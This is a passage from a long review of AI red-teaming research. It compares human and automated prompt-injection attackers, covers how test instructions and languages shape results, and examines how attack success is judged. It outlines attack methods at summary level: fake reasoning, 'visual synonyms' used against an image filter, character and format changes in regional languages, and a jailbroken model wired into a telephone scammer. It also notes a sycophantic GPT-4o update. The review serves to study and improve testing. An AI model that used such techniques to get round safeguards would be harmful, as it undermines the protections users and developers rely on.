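| Automated result | 69.5% (includes mixed work) | 69% | 84% |
| Human result | 47.6% | 100% | 13% |
| Unit of success | One user solves one challenge | Someone, or the search, breaks a scenario | Reported as a share of scenarios, but apparently an average |
| Pooling of people | None | All participants count as one attacker | Apparently none |
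| Effort | Users decided for themselves | Many people per scenario, against one run of up to 800 queries | Not stated for people; GPT-Red could test and revise its attacks |
| Target | Mostly GPT-3.5 Turbo and Mixtral | Several 2025 models with added defences | GPT-5.1 |
| Who set the scenarios | Dreadnode | The researchers, using AgentDojo tasks | Gray Swan and its partners, copied by OpenAI |

Across the studies, in order of publication, human success rates doubled in six months and then fell almost to zero, mainly because the way results were counted changed far more than people's ability did. The automated results look like steadier progress, but they come from different kinds of attacker. On Crucible, "automation" could mean any program a user had written, including a simple script that sent one variation after another. Nasr and colleagues used a language model to guide the search, and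 OpenAI trained a model specifically to attack.

The three results are compatible because the studies counted human successes differently. Automated attackers did better than a typical individual in all three comparisons, although on Crucible this may reflect who chose to automate. The crowd did better than the program in the only study that pooled people's successes. Nobody has published a pooled human figure for OpenAI's test, so it is unclear whether GPT-Red would beat a crowd.

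These results concern goals set in advance that a program could largely check, such as getting an agent to send a particular email. Such goals suit automated search well because a program can make hundreds of attempts and check each one immediately. By mid-2026, a general model could match the average competitor with one attempt at such a goal, and a specially trained model could do much better.

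### Combining the attacks

A more recent study, *Render Before Reading* (Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, 2026), used both kinds of attacker in a different way to test a defence that turns untrusted text into a picture before a model reads it. Models learn to follow instructions mainly from typed text, so the researchers expected them to be less likely to obey an instruction in a picture, even though they can read it.

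Seven experts spent a total of 144 hours attacking four models on AgentDojo's banking tasks, at a cost of about $20,000. The researchers also ran two automated attackers on the same tasks. One used reinforcement learning to find short additions to a fixed attack, and the other was a language-model agent that wrote and refined complete attacks. The researchers then combined the human and automated attacks and replayed them against six models, with and without the defence.

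The defence reduced the combined attacks' success rate from 97.6% to 9.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5, and from 83.3% to 31.0% for GPT-5.4 mini. Seven fixed attacks had exposed much less of the defended GPT-5.4 mini's vulnerability, succeeding only 7.7% of the time on a wider set of AgentDojo tasks.

These combined figures show whether any available attacker can get past the system's defenses, which matters most to a developer, but not whether the people or the programs contributed more. Even if a program beats the average person, it could miss an attack that one expert finds, and the expert could miss one that the program finds.

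### The argument over human creativity

There is a good case that human attackers are becoming unnecessary for searches with a fixed goal. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI*, a news report on GPT-Red, goes further and claims in its headline that the method has outdone anything people achieved, which OpenAI's results don't support.

Part of the case for automated attackers is that human testers are expensive. The experts in Zhang and colleagues' study cost about $139 an hour, and each spent around 21 hours on a single set of tasks. OpenAI says that human red-teaming exercises take a long time to design and run, and that they can't produce attacks in the number and variety that training requires. A program can also repeat its search whenever the model changes, without the company having to pay testers again.

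Existing human attacks also become less effective as models improve. None of the attacks that OpenAI replayed from the 2025 competition worked on GPT-5.6, while a small share of GPT-Red's new attacks in the same scenarios did. The comparison is unfair to people, who could also have written new attacks for GPT-5.6. Still, it shows that a developer needs a continuing supply of new attacks and can't rely on a stored collection of human ones. A program can provide that supply more cheaply than people can.

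Advocates of human testing argue that people find kinds of attack that programs miss. Nasr and colleagues compare attacks on language models with attacks in two older fields. In image recognition, simple algorithms proved much better than any person at finding inputs that fool a classifier. In computer security, people use automated tools, but the most important attacks still depend on human ingenuity. The researchers thought that, at the time of writing, attacks on language models were closer to those in computer security.

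Nasr and colleagues' automated search tried many disguises and formats, but on a quick review they noticed no strategy that was completely new. Human testers, who did not know what defences they faced, succeeded in nine scenarios where the search had failed. The researchers recommend that companies keep using human testers and tell them how the defences work, which should make the testers more effective.

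In the 2025 competition, Dziemian and colleagues identified five families of nearly identical attacks that worked across several tasks and models. Four of the families each came entirely from a single participant. An average success rate for all 464 participants mostly hides such contributions, although a developer may learn more from one reusable attack than from hundreds of ordinary failures.

Programs can also find new strategies. OpenAI credits an early version of GPT-Red with independently discovering the use of fake reasoning in direct attacks. Ye and colleagues found the same weakness at about the same time. Participants in the 2025 competition had also used fake reasoning, in planted instructions. Its success rate there, 4.3%, was the highest of the strategies that Dziemian and colleagues identified. This example is evidence that programs can find new kinds of attack, but weaker evidence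 that they can find attacks people would not, since several groups of people had the same idea.

The disagreement partly depends on what "new" means. It can mean a new way to make an agent leak a file, or a harm that nobody had thought to test for. GPT-Red has found new attacks of the first kind, but OpenAI accepts that people may still find scenarios that GPT-Red misses.

That is plausible, but these comparisons didn't test it, because Crucible and the two competitions rewarded participants only for reaching goals the organisers had set. A participant who noticed that a shopping agent also gave dangerous medical advice would have earned no points for it. Researchers could test the idea by giving people and programs the same system and budget, but no set goal, and counting the distinct, serious failures each group found.

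## Choosing what to test and who tests it

The instructions for a red-teaming exercise limit what it can find. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, has run two large exercises. In the first, in late 2024, testers looked for cultural stereotypes in language models. In the second, in January 2026, testers scored points only by getting an application to reveal a hidden piece of text, according to IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026). They would have earned nothing for eliciting an insulting stereotype, so the 2026 results can't show whether the applications were biased.

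Repeating the same kind of test doesn't remove this limit. Testers who fail 300,000 times to extract a password know more about password security than testers who fail 300 times, but neither group has learned anything about the system's medical advice. The choice of testers also affects what testing finds, because people most easily recognise harms they already know something about.

### How much the instructions matter

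Feffer and colleagues reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found that instructions differ in thirteen ways. Five concern the text itself: the area of risk, the length, the examples, the definitions of harm and the rules of conduct. Three concern the testers' expertise, role and incentives. The others are the system under test, the time or computing power allowed, whether everyone tests at once, the format for reporting findings and how success is judged.

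The rules of a red-teaming exercise can prevent testers from finding some types of failure. For example, one exercise at Meta capped each message at 30 words, so its testers could not have discovered many-shot jailbreaks, which need a prompt with a long series of examples.

Human testers often receive a list of things they must not do, while a model doing the testing is often told to ignore ethical limits because it might otherwise refuse to attack. Instructions for people are also more likely to focus on a specialist field such as healthcare, where the testers' knowledge is useful.

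Feffer and colleagues then tested the effect of instructions experimentally. They took five sets of instructions from real exercises run by Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute. A language model rewrote each set to target harm to people's autonomy, physical harm or psychological harm, at three levels of detail, which produced 45 sets. The broadest physical-harm version named only "physical harm", the next named loss of life, and the most specific added instructions for making a particular poison.

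A small model, GLM-4.7-Flash, wrote 100 attacks for each set and refined them automatically. With five open-weight models as targets, this came to 22,500 attacks, of which 20,812 produced usable results. Another model judged whether each reply was harmful enough to count as a success.

| Harm named in the instructions | Success rate: broad | Success rate: narrower | Success rate: specific |
|---|---|---|---|
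| Autonomy | 19.2% | 18.9% | 15.3% |
| Physical | 14.6% | 13.1% | 12.5% |
| Psychological | 20.7% | 16.0% | 22.7% |
| All three | 18.3% | 16.1% | 17.3% |

More specific instructions reduced success for two of the harms, but the most specific ones worked best for psychological harm. The size of the effect depended on the target. For harm to autonomy, the rate on one small Mistral model fell from 23.8% with broad instructions to 9.7% with the most specific ones. For physical harm on GLM-5.2, the largest target, it fell from 13.9% with broad instructions to about 5% with either of the two more specific sets. Feffer and colleagues suggest that naming a severe harm makes a well-guarded model refuse. An attacker with broad instructions may also choose milder harms that are easier to produce. The success rate counts mild and severe harms equally, so a higher rate doesn't necessarily mean a better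 test.

Short and long instructions led to success rates of 18.0% and 19.2%, compared with 14.9% for medium-length ones. Instructions with examples did better than those without (21.7% against 14.4%), while instructions that defined the harm did worse than those that didn't (15.1% against 18.7%). The results for examples and definitions are weaker evidence, because both came with the original templates. Only two of the five templates had examples and only two had definitions, so some other difference between the templates could be responsible.

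The effects were modest. Level of detail, length, examples and definitions together explained about 6% of the variation in whether an attack worked. A typical change in the harm being tested multiplied the odds of success by 1.24, which would raise a 17% success rate to about 20%. A typical change of target model multiplied the odds by 1.31, which would raise the same rate to about 21%. Feffer and colleagues conclude that the choice of harm matters nearly as much as the choice of model. That may hold only for targets as similar as these five, since success rates in Scale AI's cyberattack tests ranged from below 1% to 44%. The main patterns held when a leading commercial model replaced the attacker or the target.

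All the attackers were models, so the experiment can't show how the same instructions would affect people. Feffer and colleagues suggest that a definition of harm might make a model cautious, but it might help a person understand the task. People also get bored, ask the organisers questions and draw on their own experience. The researchers describe their simulations as a reason to study human testers, not a substitute for studying them.

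They recommend publishing the instructions along with the results, or at least describing them if the full text could help attackers. Otherwise, when an exercise finds few psychological harms, readers can't tell whether the model was safe or the testers hardly looked for them.

### Working back from a harm

Bullwinkel and colleagues' advice to start from possible harms can help a team choose its instructions. For example, a team testing an assistant that summarises patients' records could start from the possibility of a patient getting the wrong dose and ask how a summary could cause that. The model might drop a decimal point, confuse two patients with the same name or follow an instruction planted in a referral letter. A team that started from a list of known attacks might spend its time on jailbreaks and report that the assistant could write an offensive poem. It would probably miss the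 first two errors, because only the planted instruction requires an attacker.

Microsoft's red team took this approach when a new model seemed unusually persuasive. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe how the team started with the harm, a person losing money or personal details to a scam, and asked what a scammer would need. The testers used a jailbreak to get the model to accept the task, gave it information on persuasion, and connected it to speech-to-text and text-to-speech software so it could talk to people aloud. The result was an automated telephone scammer. This proof of concept shows that the parts can work together, but not how many people would be fooled.

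Working back from a harm requires someone to think of the harm first, which Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge is often difficult. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) explain in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* that OpenAI therefore uses two kinds of instructions. When the company is looking for unfamiliar risks, it lets testers explore as they like. In more structured tests, it gives them particular areas and threat models.

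### What outside experts add

OpenAI has used outside testers for its major releases since the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. Its own staff usually set the first priorities, because they know how the model was developed and see the early results. The outside testers then suggest other priorities or refine the existing ones. For GPT-4, the priorities included the natural sciences, cybersecurity and whether the model would seek power. For DALL-E 3, misleading images and bias mattered more, so the company needed different testers.

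Subject experts can try tasks that other testers wouldn't know how to set. Scientists helped OpenAI examine its o1 models' ability to develop protocols for biological experiments and their knowledge of laboratory safety. A layperson may find a protocol with a dangerous mistake as convincing as a correct one.

External testers have also found failures that are easy to understand in hindsight. During tests of GPT-4o's speech feature, the model sometimes imitated the user's voice when it replied. Testers of DALL-E found that they could get around its block on sexual images with "visual synonyms", descriptions of permitted things that look like forbidden ones. OpenAI strengthened the block before release. Ahmad and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate the value of external testing, so the examples don't show how often outsiders find something that staff would have missed.

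The version and interface that outsiders receive also affect what they can find. Testing an early model without safeguards shows what the model can do, but the findings may be out of date by the time the company releases it. Testing the finished product gives the most realistic results, but by then the public is already using it. Direct access lets testers send messages with a program, while the ordinary product shows them what a user would see.

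Ahmad and colleagues argue that outside testers make results more trustworthy by reducing conflicts of interest. But the testers' independence is limited when the company chooses them, the version of the model they test and the main areas of risk. The company also decides what to do with their findings. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic, even though some expert testers had felt that something was off.

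In July 2026, Microsoft announced the External Red Team Alliance (EXTRA), which funds 18 university laboratories on six continents without setting their research agenda. According to Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*, the company is doing this because many of the most serious failures require specialist, linguistic or regional knowledge that no internal team can fully reproduce. The programme also includes a network of specialists who can join Microsoft's own tests.

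The grants are small. *Professor Emily Tseng's lab receives support through Microsoft's new AI safety initiative* (Pistorius, 2026) reports a $25,000 gift to a University of Washington laboratory, and NYU (2026) reports the same amount for its Alignment Research Group. Experts cost $139 an hour in Zhang and colleagues' study of a prompt-injection defence, and at that rate $25,000 would pay for about 180 hours of testing. The gifts are unrestricted, so the laboratories may spend them on other safety research. EXTRA is evidence that a large company thinks its own red team isn't enough, but the announcement describes plans and gives no findings.

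### Testing in other languages and cultures

Local testers can identify harms that a test written elsewhere might well leave out, such as caste bias. In Singapore's 2024 exercise, 54 experts in fields such as linguistics and sociology from nine Asian countries tested four models, according to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025). They first held workshops to decide which kinds of bias mattered most in each country. The groups from Singapore and Malaysia chose race, religion and social class. India's group chose gender, religion and caste, and South Korea's chose gender, region and physical appearance.

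The testers posed as ordinary users and collected 1,335 biased replies in half a day. Questions that invited praise for a group worked particularly well. For example, models named the province with the prettiest people, though they might not have named the one with the ugliest if asked.

Testers got 86.1% of the biased replies with a single message, but the scoring encouraged single messages because the organisers wanted to turn them into a benchmark. Regional languages accounted for 69.4% of the biased replies and English for 30.6%, but these shares don't show how often attempts in each group succeeded. If testers had also made 69.4% of their attempts in regional languages, the split would mean that the models were equally biased in both. IMDA also notes that the testers' language skills affected the result.

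The 2026 exercise published success rates. More than 80 people from 14 countries spent three hours on seven tasks in both English and a regional language. The applications used two fairly small open models, and success meant getting one to reveal its hidden text.

| Type of attack | Success rate in English | Average success rate in regional languages |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding the purpose of a request in the nuances of a language | 48.15% | 58.90% |
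| Changing characters or the format of the text | 21.59% | 52.54% |
| Using politeness, authority or social customs | 37.56% | 26.26% |
| Presenting the request as part of another task | 46.28% | 47.25% |

The applications were generally weaker in regional languages than in English. The gap was by far the largest when testers changed the characters or format of a request. Presenting the request as another task worked almost equally well in both, and social approaches succeeded more often in English. The regional averages also combine very different languages, from Chinese to Lao. Vietnamese testers solved the easy tasks within 30 minutes, but their approach did not work nearly as well in Malay. A company that has tested its product in one language besides English therefore can't assume that the results will be similar in others.

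According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), one tester needed 1.09 hours and 58 techniques to break an application in English, but succeeded immediately in Khmer with one simple question. IMDA found that identical prompts sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed, so luck may have played a part. The English and Khmer requests were also worded differently, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the language.

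Microsoft, by contrast, found that refusals learned in English carried over well to Chinese, Spanish and Dutch, but models have far more text to learn from in those languages than in Khmer or Lao. Microsoft also mostly tested whether the model would refuse, using harms it had already defined. Translating an English list of harms into Hindi would test whether refusals carry over, but it wouldn't add harms missing from the list, such as those related to caste.

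Language can also affect a product with a narrow purpose. GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk* (2026) describes a test of a Thai bank's chatbot for explaining staff benefits. Testers wrote to it in Thai, Thai in Roman letters, English and a mixture of Thai and English. When they asked in Thai about the stock market, it named specific shares in a way that could pass for investment advice. The article gives no result for the same question in English, so the chatbot might have made this mistake in any language. Testing the mixture was still sensible, because bilingual employees often write that way.

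Governments have started to share this work. Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* describes a joint exercise, led by Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom, to improve how models are tested in different languages. IMDA is looking for ways to automate its tests because human testing and labelling take so much work.

### Ordinary users and people at risk

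Ordinary users don't need special knowledge to notice that a reply is insulting or useless. In December 2024, IMDA followed its expert exercise with an online one involving 308 people from seven countries. Trained reviewers accepted 61% of the replies that the online participants reported as biased (1,887 of 3,104), compared with 60% of the experts' reports. Online participants were therefore about as likely as the experts to be right when they reported bias, although they worked under different conditions and produced far fewer accepted reports per person.

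Members of an at-risk group may notice harms that others miss. An outsider might not recognise a coded insult, or a polite remark that people in that group have heard all their lives. For its exercise, KAIST recruited people who had been targets of stereotypes in Korea and asked them to draw harmful replies from chatbots.

Such testing can distress testers, because someone who has suffered from a stereotype has to provoke it repeatedly and read the results. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend that red teams let testers stop when they need to and give them mental health support. Automation doesn't remove the problem entirely, since Feffer and colleagues still had to read accounts of murder, abuse and self-harm when they reviewed their machine-written attacks.

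### Whether testing is too narrow and comes too late

Public red-teaming first became prominent in 2023, when the hacker conference DEF CON hosted what Majumdar and colleagues describe as the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to then. Critics have since questioned how much influence such events give the public. For *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues interviewed 26 people and observed three public events. They found that the public could only evaluate systems that companies had already built, and had no direct say in systems still in development. They also credited the events with teaching people how AI systems fail.

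For example, suppose a city invites residents to test a chatbot that handles applications for housing benefit. Residents can report that it gives wrong answers or is rude to people with poor English. But the form has no place to say that the city should have hired more staff instead, and the city has already paid for the chatbot.

Majumdar and colleagues want red-teaming to cover seven stages of a system's life: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. At inception, a red team would ask whether the problem needs AI at all, whom the system might harm and what it must never do. During design, the team would ask how users might come to rely on it too much. Answering these questions takes lawyers, managers and people who know the setting where the system will be used, as well as engineers. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* had warned in 2024 that presenting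 red-teaming as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater".

Most of the products Microsoft's red team had tested by October 2024 were larger systems, which partly answers the criticism that developers test only models. But testing a chatbot together with its database doesn't address whether a city should use it.

There are also practical reasons for testing late. Ahmad and colleagues point out that findings from an early version may be useless once the model changes, and that legal concerns or trade secrets can make it impractical to involve outsiders. These are good reasons not to send every early version to the public, but weaker reasons to leave the public out of decisions about a product's purpose, because people can discuss what a benefits chatbot should do without seeing its code.

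Some companies consult people outside formal tests. Microsoft says in its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* that it is listening to teenagers about healthy ways to interact with AI and investing in languages poorly represented in training data. Consulting teenagers could give the public some of the earlier influence the critics want, if their views reach the people who design the products.

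The critics are right about what late testing can't change. Their evidence that earlier involvement would prevent more harm is weaker. It comes from interviews, observation and experience in other fields, not from comparing products developed with and without such involvement.

### Who notices a new kind of harm

Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that defining new kinds of harm is a job for people, and that only people can assess the full range of ways users might interact with an AI system. The examples so far mostly fit this view. People put caste on the list in Singapore's exercise, and people thought of connecting a persuasive model to a telephone voice.

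However, models can propose many things to test. Beutel and colleagues had a language model write thousands of different goals for their attacker. In Feffer and colleagues' experiment, the attacker often received only a broad label, such as "physical harm", and had to generate specific cases itself. For physical harm and harm to autonomy, its attacks succeeded more often with the broad label than with a more specific one. People therefore don't need to write every test case, and requiring it may even make a search less productive.

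This experiment doesn't show whether models can identify a kind of harm that nobody has named, because it didn't test that. Feffer and colleagues took their three harms from a list that other researchers had compiled with the help of people affected by AI. The attacker filled in the details, and the judge model looked for familiar kinds of harmful replies.

A program that compared voices could easily have caught GPT-4o imitating users' voices, but someone would have had to suspect the problem first to write the program. A model told to listen to the recordings and report anything strange might also have noticed, since there is no obvious reason why only a person could hear that the voice had changed.

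Noticing something strange is different from deciding that it is harmful. Some users might like a chatbot that talks in their own voice, while others might find it frightening or worry about fraud. A model can list those reactions, but the company still has to decide whether to block the feature. Sycophancy raised the same difficulty. OpenAI's staff knew of the risk before the GPT-4o update but had not included it in their tests.

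## Deciding what counts as a failure

Before testers can report an attack success rate, someone or something must decide which replies count as failures, and that decision can change the rate severalfold. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) gave the same 520 replies from one model to eight evaluators. The resulting success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%.

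They also reviewed 76 academic papers on red-teaming language models, 66 of which reported an attack success rate. Only five papers developed their own definition of harm, 23 took one from earlier work, 18 left it to the model that judged the replies, and 23 gave none. Researchers who use a ready-made classifier also adopt its maker's list of harms, whether or not it suits their study. The review covers papers from major conferences up to June 2025, so it doesn't show how companies define harm in their own tests.

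### Eight evaluators and one set of replies

Wan and colleagues attacked two small Meta models, Llama 2 and Llama 3, using 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, a widely used collection. One attack added an optimised string to each request, and the other removed the refusal direction from the model's activations. The evaluators were a filter that looks for refusal phrases, three safety classifiers, and GPT-4o as a judge with four different sets of instructions. Wan also labelled the 1,040 replies to the optimised strings, without seeing the evaluators' verdicts, and counted 48 successes.

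All eight evaluators rejected 918 of those replies and accepted ten. They agreed about plain refusals but split over the remaining 112 replies, which included 39 of the 48 successes.

Simple agreement hides this problem. Because successes were so rare, an evaluator that called every reply safe would have agreed with Wan 95% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would happen by chance:

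κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce. Suppose two people judge 100 replies. Each marks ten as harmful, and five of those are the same. They agree on those five and on the 85 that neither marked, or 90% in all. If each had picked ten replies at random, they would have agreed on about 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82%. Their kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44.

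The table compares each evaluator's judgments with Wan's labels. A false alarm is a reply that the evaluator counted as a success but Wan did not.

| Evaluator | Success rate, Llama 2 | Success rate, Llama 3 | Successes missed (of 48) | False alarms | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan's labels | 4.2% | 5.0% | – | – | – |
| Refusal-phrase filter | 6.7% | 6.3% | 7 | 27 | 0.69 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 6.7% | 5.8% | 3 | 20 | 0.79 |
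| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% | 21 | 6 | 0.65 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% | 35 | 45 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4o, scale, no stated criteria | 4.6% | 4.6% | 16 | 16 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, no stated criteria | 4.4% | 5.2% | 10 | 12 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4o, scale, stated criteria | 6.3% | 6.2% | 7 | 24 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, stated criteria | 4.4% | 4.6% | 9 | 8 | 0.81 |

OpenAI Moderation agreed with Wan on 92% of the replies, but its kappa was only 0.21.

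Two of the classifiers also disagreed about which model was weaker. The HarmBench classifier found more successes against Llama 2, and OpenAI Moderation found more against Llama 3, while Wan's labels showed little difference. The gap between the models could be chance for the HarmBench classifier but probably isn't for OpenAI Moderation. The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of the 26 labelled successes on Llama 3, and 14 of those were answers to requests for misinformation, such as fake news. OpenAI Moderation, which read only the reply, raised 34 false alarms on Llama 3. Of these, 32 appear to have been refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or weapons.

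The scoring rule matters as well. One GPT-4o judge rated harm from 1 to 5. The attack success rate was 4.6% when a score of 3 or more counted as a success, and 1.3% when only a 5 did.

Large differences remained when the evaluator changed. Removing the refusal direction worked far better than the optimised strings under all eight evaluators, though the gap ranged from 58 to 91 percentage points. A difference of two or three points is much more likely to disappear under a different evaluator.

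All the human labels came from one person, Wan, who applied a criterion written after a practice round. A kappa of 0.81 therefore means that a judge agreed closely with Wan about what was harmful, and another annotator might have ranked the evaluators differently. The target models and the GPT-4o judge are also old. The experiment is good evidence that the choice of evaluator can reverse a conclusion, but not of how often this happens.

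### Doing as asked and causing harm

According to Wan and colleagues, some of the disagreement arises because evaluators often merge two questions: whether the model did what the user asked, and whether its output could cause harm. In their main example, a user asks a model for fake news, and the model writes an obvious joke about a Tesla that runs on pizza and adds that the story is false.

The model largely did as asked and wrote an invented news story. A refusal-phrase filter finds no refusal, so it records a successful attack. A person looking for plausible harm would record a failed attack, because the model had labelled the story as false and no one would believe it. A classifier's verdict may depend on whether its list of harms includes misinformation, which OpenAI Moderation's list does not.

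A believable story that a bank was about to collapse would meet both tests. In another of the study's cases, a model agreed to a request for bomb-making instructions and then gave a recipe for a sauce. That reply meets neither. Harm can also occur when nobody has asked for anything forbidden, as when a chatbot deepens a grieving user's despair, and an evaluator that checks only for compliance with harmful requests can't detect it.

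Wan's criterion depended on how serious the request was. For weapons or hacking, a reply that gave steps towards the goal counted as a failure even if the steps wouldn't work. Fake news counted only if it was plausible enough to cause harm. This distinction is reasonable because a model that offers a faulty weapon design has still complied with the request, and a more capable successor might get the design right. But a success rate that includes such replies overstates the danger from the present model.

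*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of model judges, counted a reply as harmful if it complied with a harmful request, so malicious code counted even if it wouldn't run. People labelled 6,642 replies that an automatic judge had flagged as harmful, and agreed with it on only 1,437 (22%). On average, four other judges did only slightly better than a coin toss at separating the harmful replies from the harmless ones. Because the study included only flagged replies, difficult cases were over-represented, and judges should do better on ordinary replies.

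The audit also found that some attacks, especially those that make thousands of attempts, owed much of their reported success to the judge's mistakes. The researchers suggest multiplying the reported success rate by the share of the judge's flags that are correct. If a judge reports a 40% success rate and half of its flags are correct, the corrected rate is 20%. The correction doesn't account for successes the judge missed.

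### When two success rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues compare attack success rates to survival rates in medical trials. If more patients survived two years on a new drug than survived three years on the old one, that wouldn't show that the new drug was better. The researchers argue that success rates can be compared only if they estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare, and if each rate measures its quantity accurately.

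One published study reported 89% success for its own jailbreak method and 31% for a rival. The study generated 392 replies to each request for its own method and picked the one most likely to count as a success, but generated only one for the rival. If each reply had a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 would succeed 98% of the time, so the difference in success rates doesn't show which method was better.

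Chouldechova and colleagues tested how much repetition could achieve alone by sending 160 supposedly harmful requests to Llama 2, 50 times each, without any jailbreak. They used a setting that made the replies highly random. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. In an earlier study that made about 50 attempts per request, the best of 17 jailbreak methods scored 88% on the same model. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't exactly comparable, but a new method should beat simple repetition before anyone calls it effective.

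Many of those 160 requests were not really harmful either. One asked how creators of adult content manage their online presence. Ten were in the category for political activities, and Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy in only one case. A model may look unsafe because it gives useful answers to the other nine.

A judge's errors can also make equally safe models look different. If *a* is the true success rate, *c* is the share of real successes that the judge catches, and *f* is the share of harmless replies that it wrongly flags, then on average

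reported rate = *c* × *a* + *f* × (1 − *a*).

Suppose attacks succeed 50% of the time against each of two models. For the first model, the judge catches 76% of successes and wrongly flags 16% of harmless replies, so the measured success rate is 46%. For the second, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%, so the measured rate is 60%. The judge is right 80% of the time on both models, so its overall accuracy doesn't show that the comparison is skewed.

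In Wan and colleagues' experiment, the HarmBench classifier caught 77% of the attacks labelled successful on Llama 2 but only 38% on Llama 3. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend reporting a judge's errors separately for each model and each attack method, which requires human labels for a sample of each.

These conditions apply only to comparisons. A red team that gets an assistant to reveal one customer's password has found a real failure, regardless of how often the attack succeeds.

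### Why some replies need an expert

Microsoft's red team uses model judges for simple tasks, such as recognising hate speech or explicit sexual content. Bullwinkel and colleagues found them less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity and weapons-related science. In several operations, the team needed experts to assess replies that neither the testers nor a model could evaluate. Their account gives no error rates and dates from January 2025, so newer judges may do better.

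Wan and colleagues noticed while labelling that it can be hard to tell from an answer's appearance whether it would work. An annotator who can program can tell whether a piece of code would run, but may accept an invented claim about an unfamiliar country.

In cybersecurity, a correct technical assessment isn't enough to decide what counts as a failure, because defenders and attackers use the same tools. A security team might use a port scanner to find and close open entry points on a network, while a criminal might use it to find a way in. Oathout and colleagues describe how Scale AI deals with this by scoring the request and the reply separately.

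Graders score the user's request before they read the reply, because how dangerous the reply is can affect how malicious the request looks. They then score how much closer the reply brought the user to causing harm, by asking what the user would still have to supply. A user who receives working code still needs a target, while one who receives only an explanation must also write the code.

The two scores together determine how serious a finding is. If a model supplies a working scanner to a user who wants to check their own code, the finding has medium severity. If the user has named a victim, the same scanner is a critical finding, and even describing a method counts as a failure. Graders score the whole conversation, so an attacker can't avoid detection by dividing a job into harmless-looking pieces. They also count the refusal of a legitimate request as a failure.

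Scale AI sells this kind of testing, so it benefits if developers believe they need elaborate grading and expert testers. Its reason for scoring the request first is still sound, but only a comparison with ordinary grading would show how much the method improves results. The company recommends experts for judging whether something a coding agent has built is dangerous, but it let a language model judge the replies in its September 2026 test of cyberattack requests.

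### How closely model judges match experts

In *FUSE* (2026), Jin, Zhang and colleagues compared a model judge with three experts in chemical and biological safety. The experts scored 50 conversations for how well a model had resisted an attacker, and 50 replies for how usable any harmful content was. Their intraclass correlation was 0.91 for resistance and 0.85 for usability. This is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the items rather than between the raters. The experts' agreement with one another on whether a conversation was safe, borderline or unsafe, corrected for chance (kappa), was 0.71, while the judge's agreement with the experts was 0.52.

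The judge put the items in roughly the same order as the experts, but its scores were too high. It gave the conversations an average of 82.5 out of 100 for resistance, compared with the experts' 58.7. A regulator with a pass mark of 70 would have reached opposite conclusions from the two averages. The judge also overrated how usable the harmful replies were, by 18 points. Jin and colleagues therefore use it to rank models, not to measure absolute risk. Their judge was GPT-4o mini, a small, old model, so the result is weak evidence about the best current judges.

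Model judges have done better at applying specific medical criteria. *MeditronFO* (2026) tested an open model, Gemma-4-31B, on HealthBench, an OpenAI collection of health conversations for which physicians wrote criteria describing a good reply. The test used 29,511 judgements by physicians of whether a reply met a criterion. On a scale from 0 to 1 that gives equal weight to "met" and "not met", the model scored 0.698 against the physicians' judgements, and the physicians scored 0.672 against one another's.

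*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) reports a similar figure for GPT-4.1, 0.709, and a range of 0.57 to 0.73 among physicians, depending on the theme. Physicians disagreed in about 22.5% of cases, which limits how high any grader can score. A model can therefore apply these criteria about as consistently as another physician would. This is consistent with Microsoft's experience, because physicians had already done the expert work of deciding what a good reply should contain.

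Automated judging gives weaker results when the criterion leaves more to interpretation. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a model and two mental health experts agreed on 78% to 87% of verdicts about harmful counselling replies. Chance alone would have produced high agreement, so kappa, which corrects for chance, was only 0.33 to 0.39. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that models were better at recognising explicit harm, such as violence, than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. Different models also gave conflicting verdicts on the same reply.

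### When the experts disagree

One objection to relying on human judges is that they are inconsistent too. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) provides strong evidence for this. Three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot replies to invented mental health messages, using the same detailed scales after practising together for 90 minutes. Even so, their agreement was low, with intraclass correlations from 0.087 to 0.295 depending on the quality they were rating. They disagreed more about replies involving suicide and self-harm than about replies involving attention disorders.

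The disagreement was systematic. On whether a reply made the chatbot's limits clear, one psychiatrist gave 92% of the replies a 2 out of 5, including 163 of the 170 that a colleague gave a 4. Interviews showed that the stricter psychiatrist gave high marks only if the chatbot reminded users that it was an AI and not a professional. The more lenient one was satisfied if the chatbot didn't claim to offer therapy and suggested professional help.

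Each psychiatrist applied a standard consistently, but their standards differed. More practice might not have helped, and Jafari and colleagues point out that an average of the two ratings would represent neither view. But once someone decides whether the reminder is required, checking for it is easy, and a model could probably do it.

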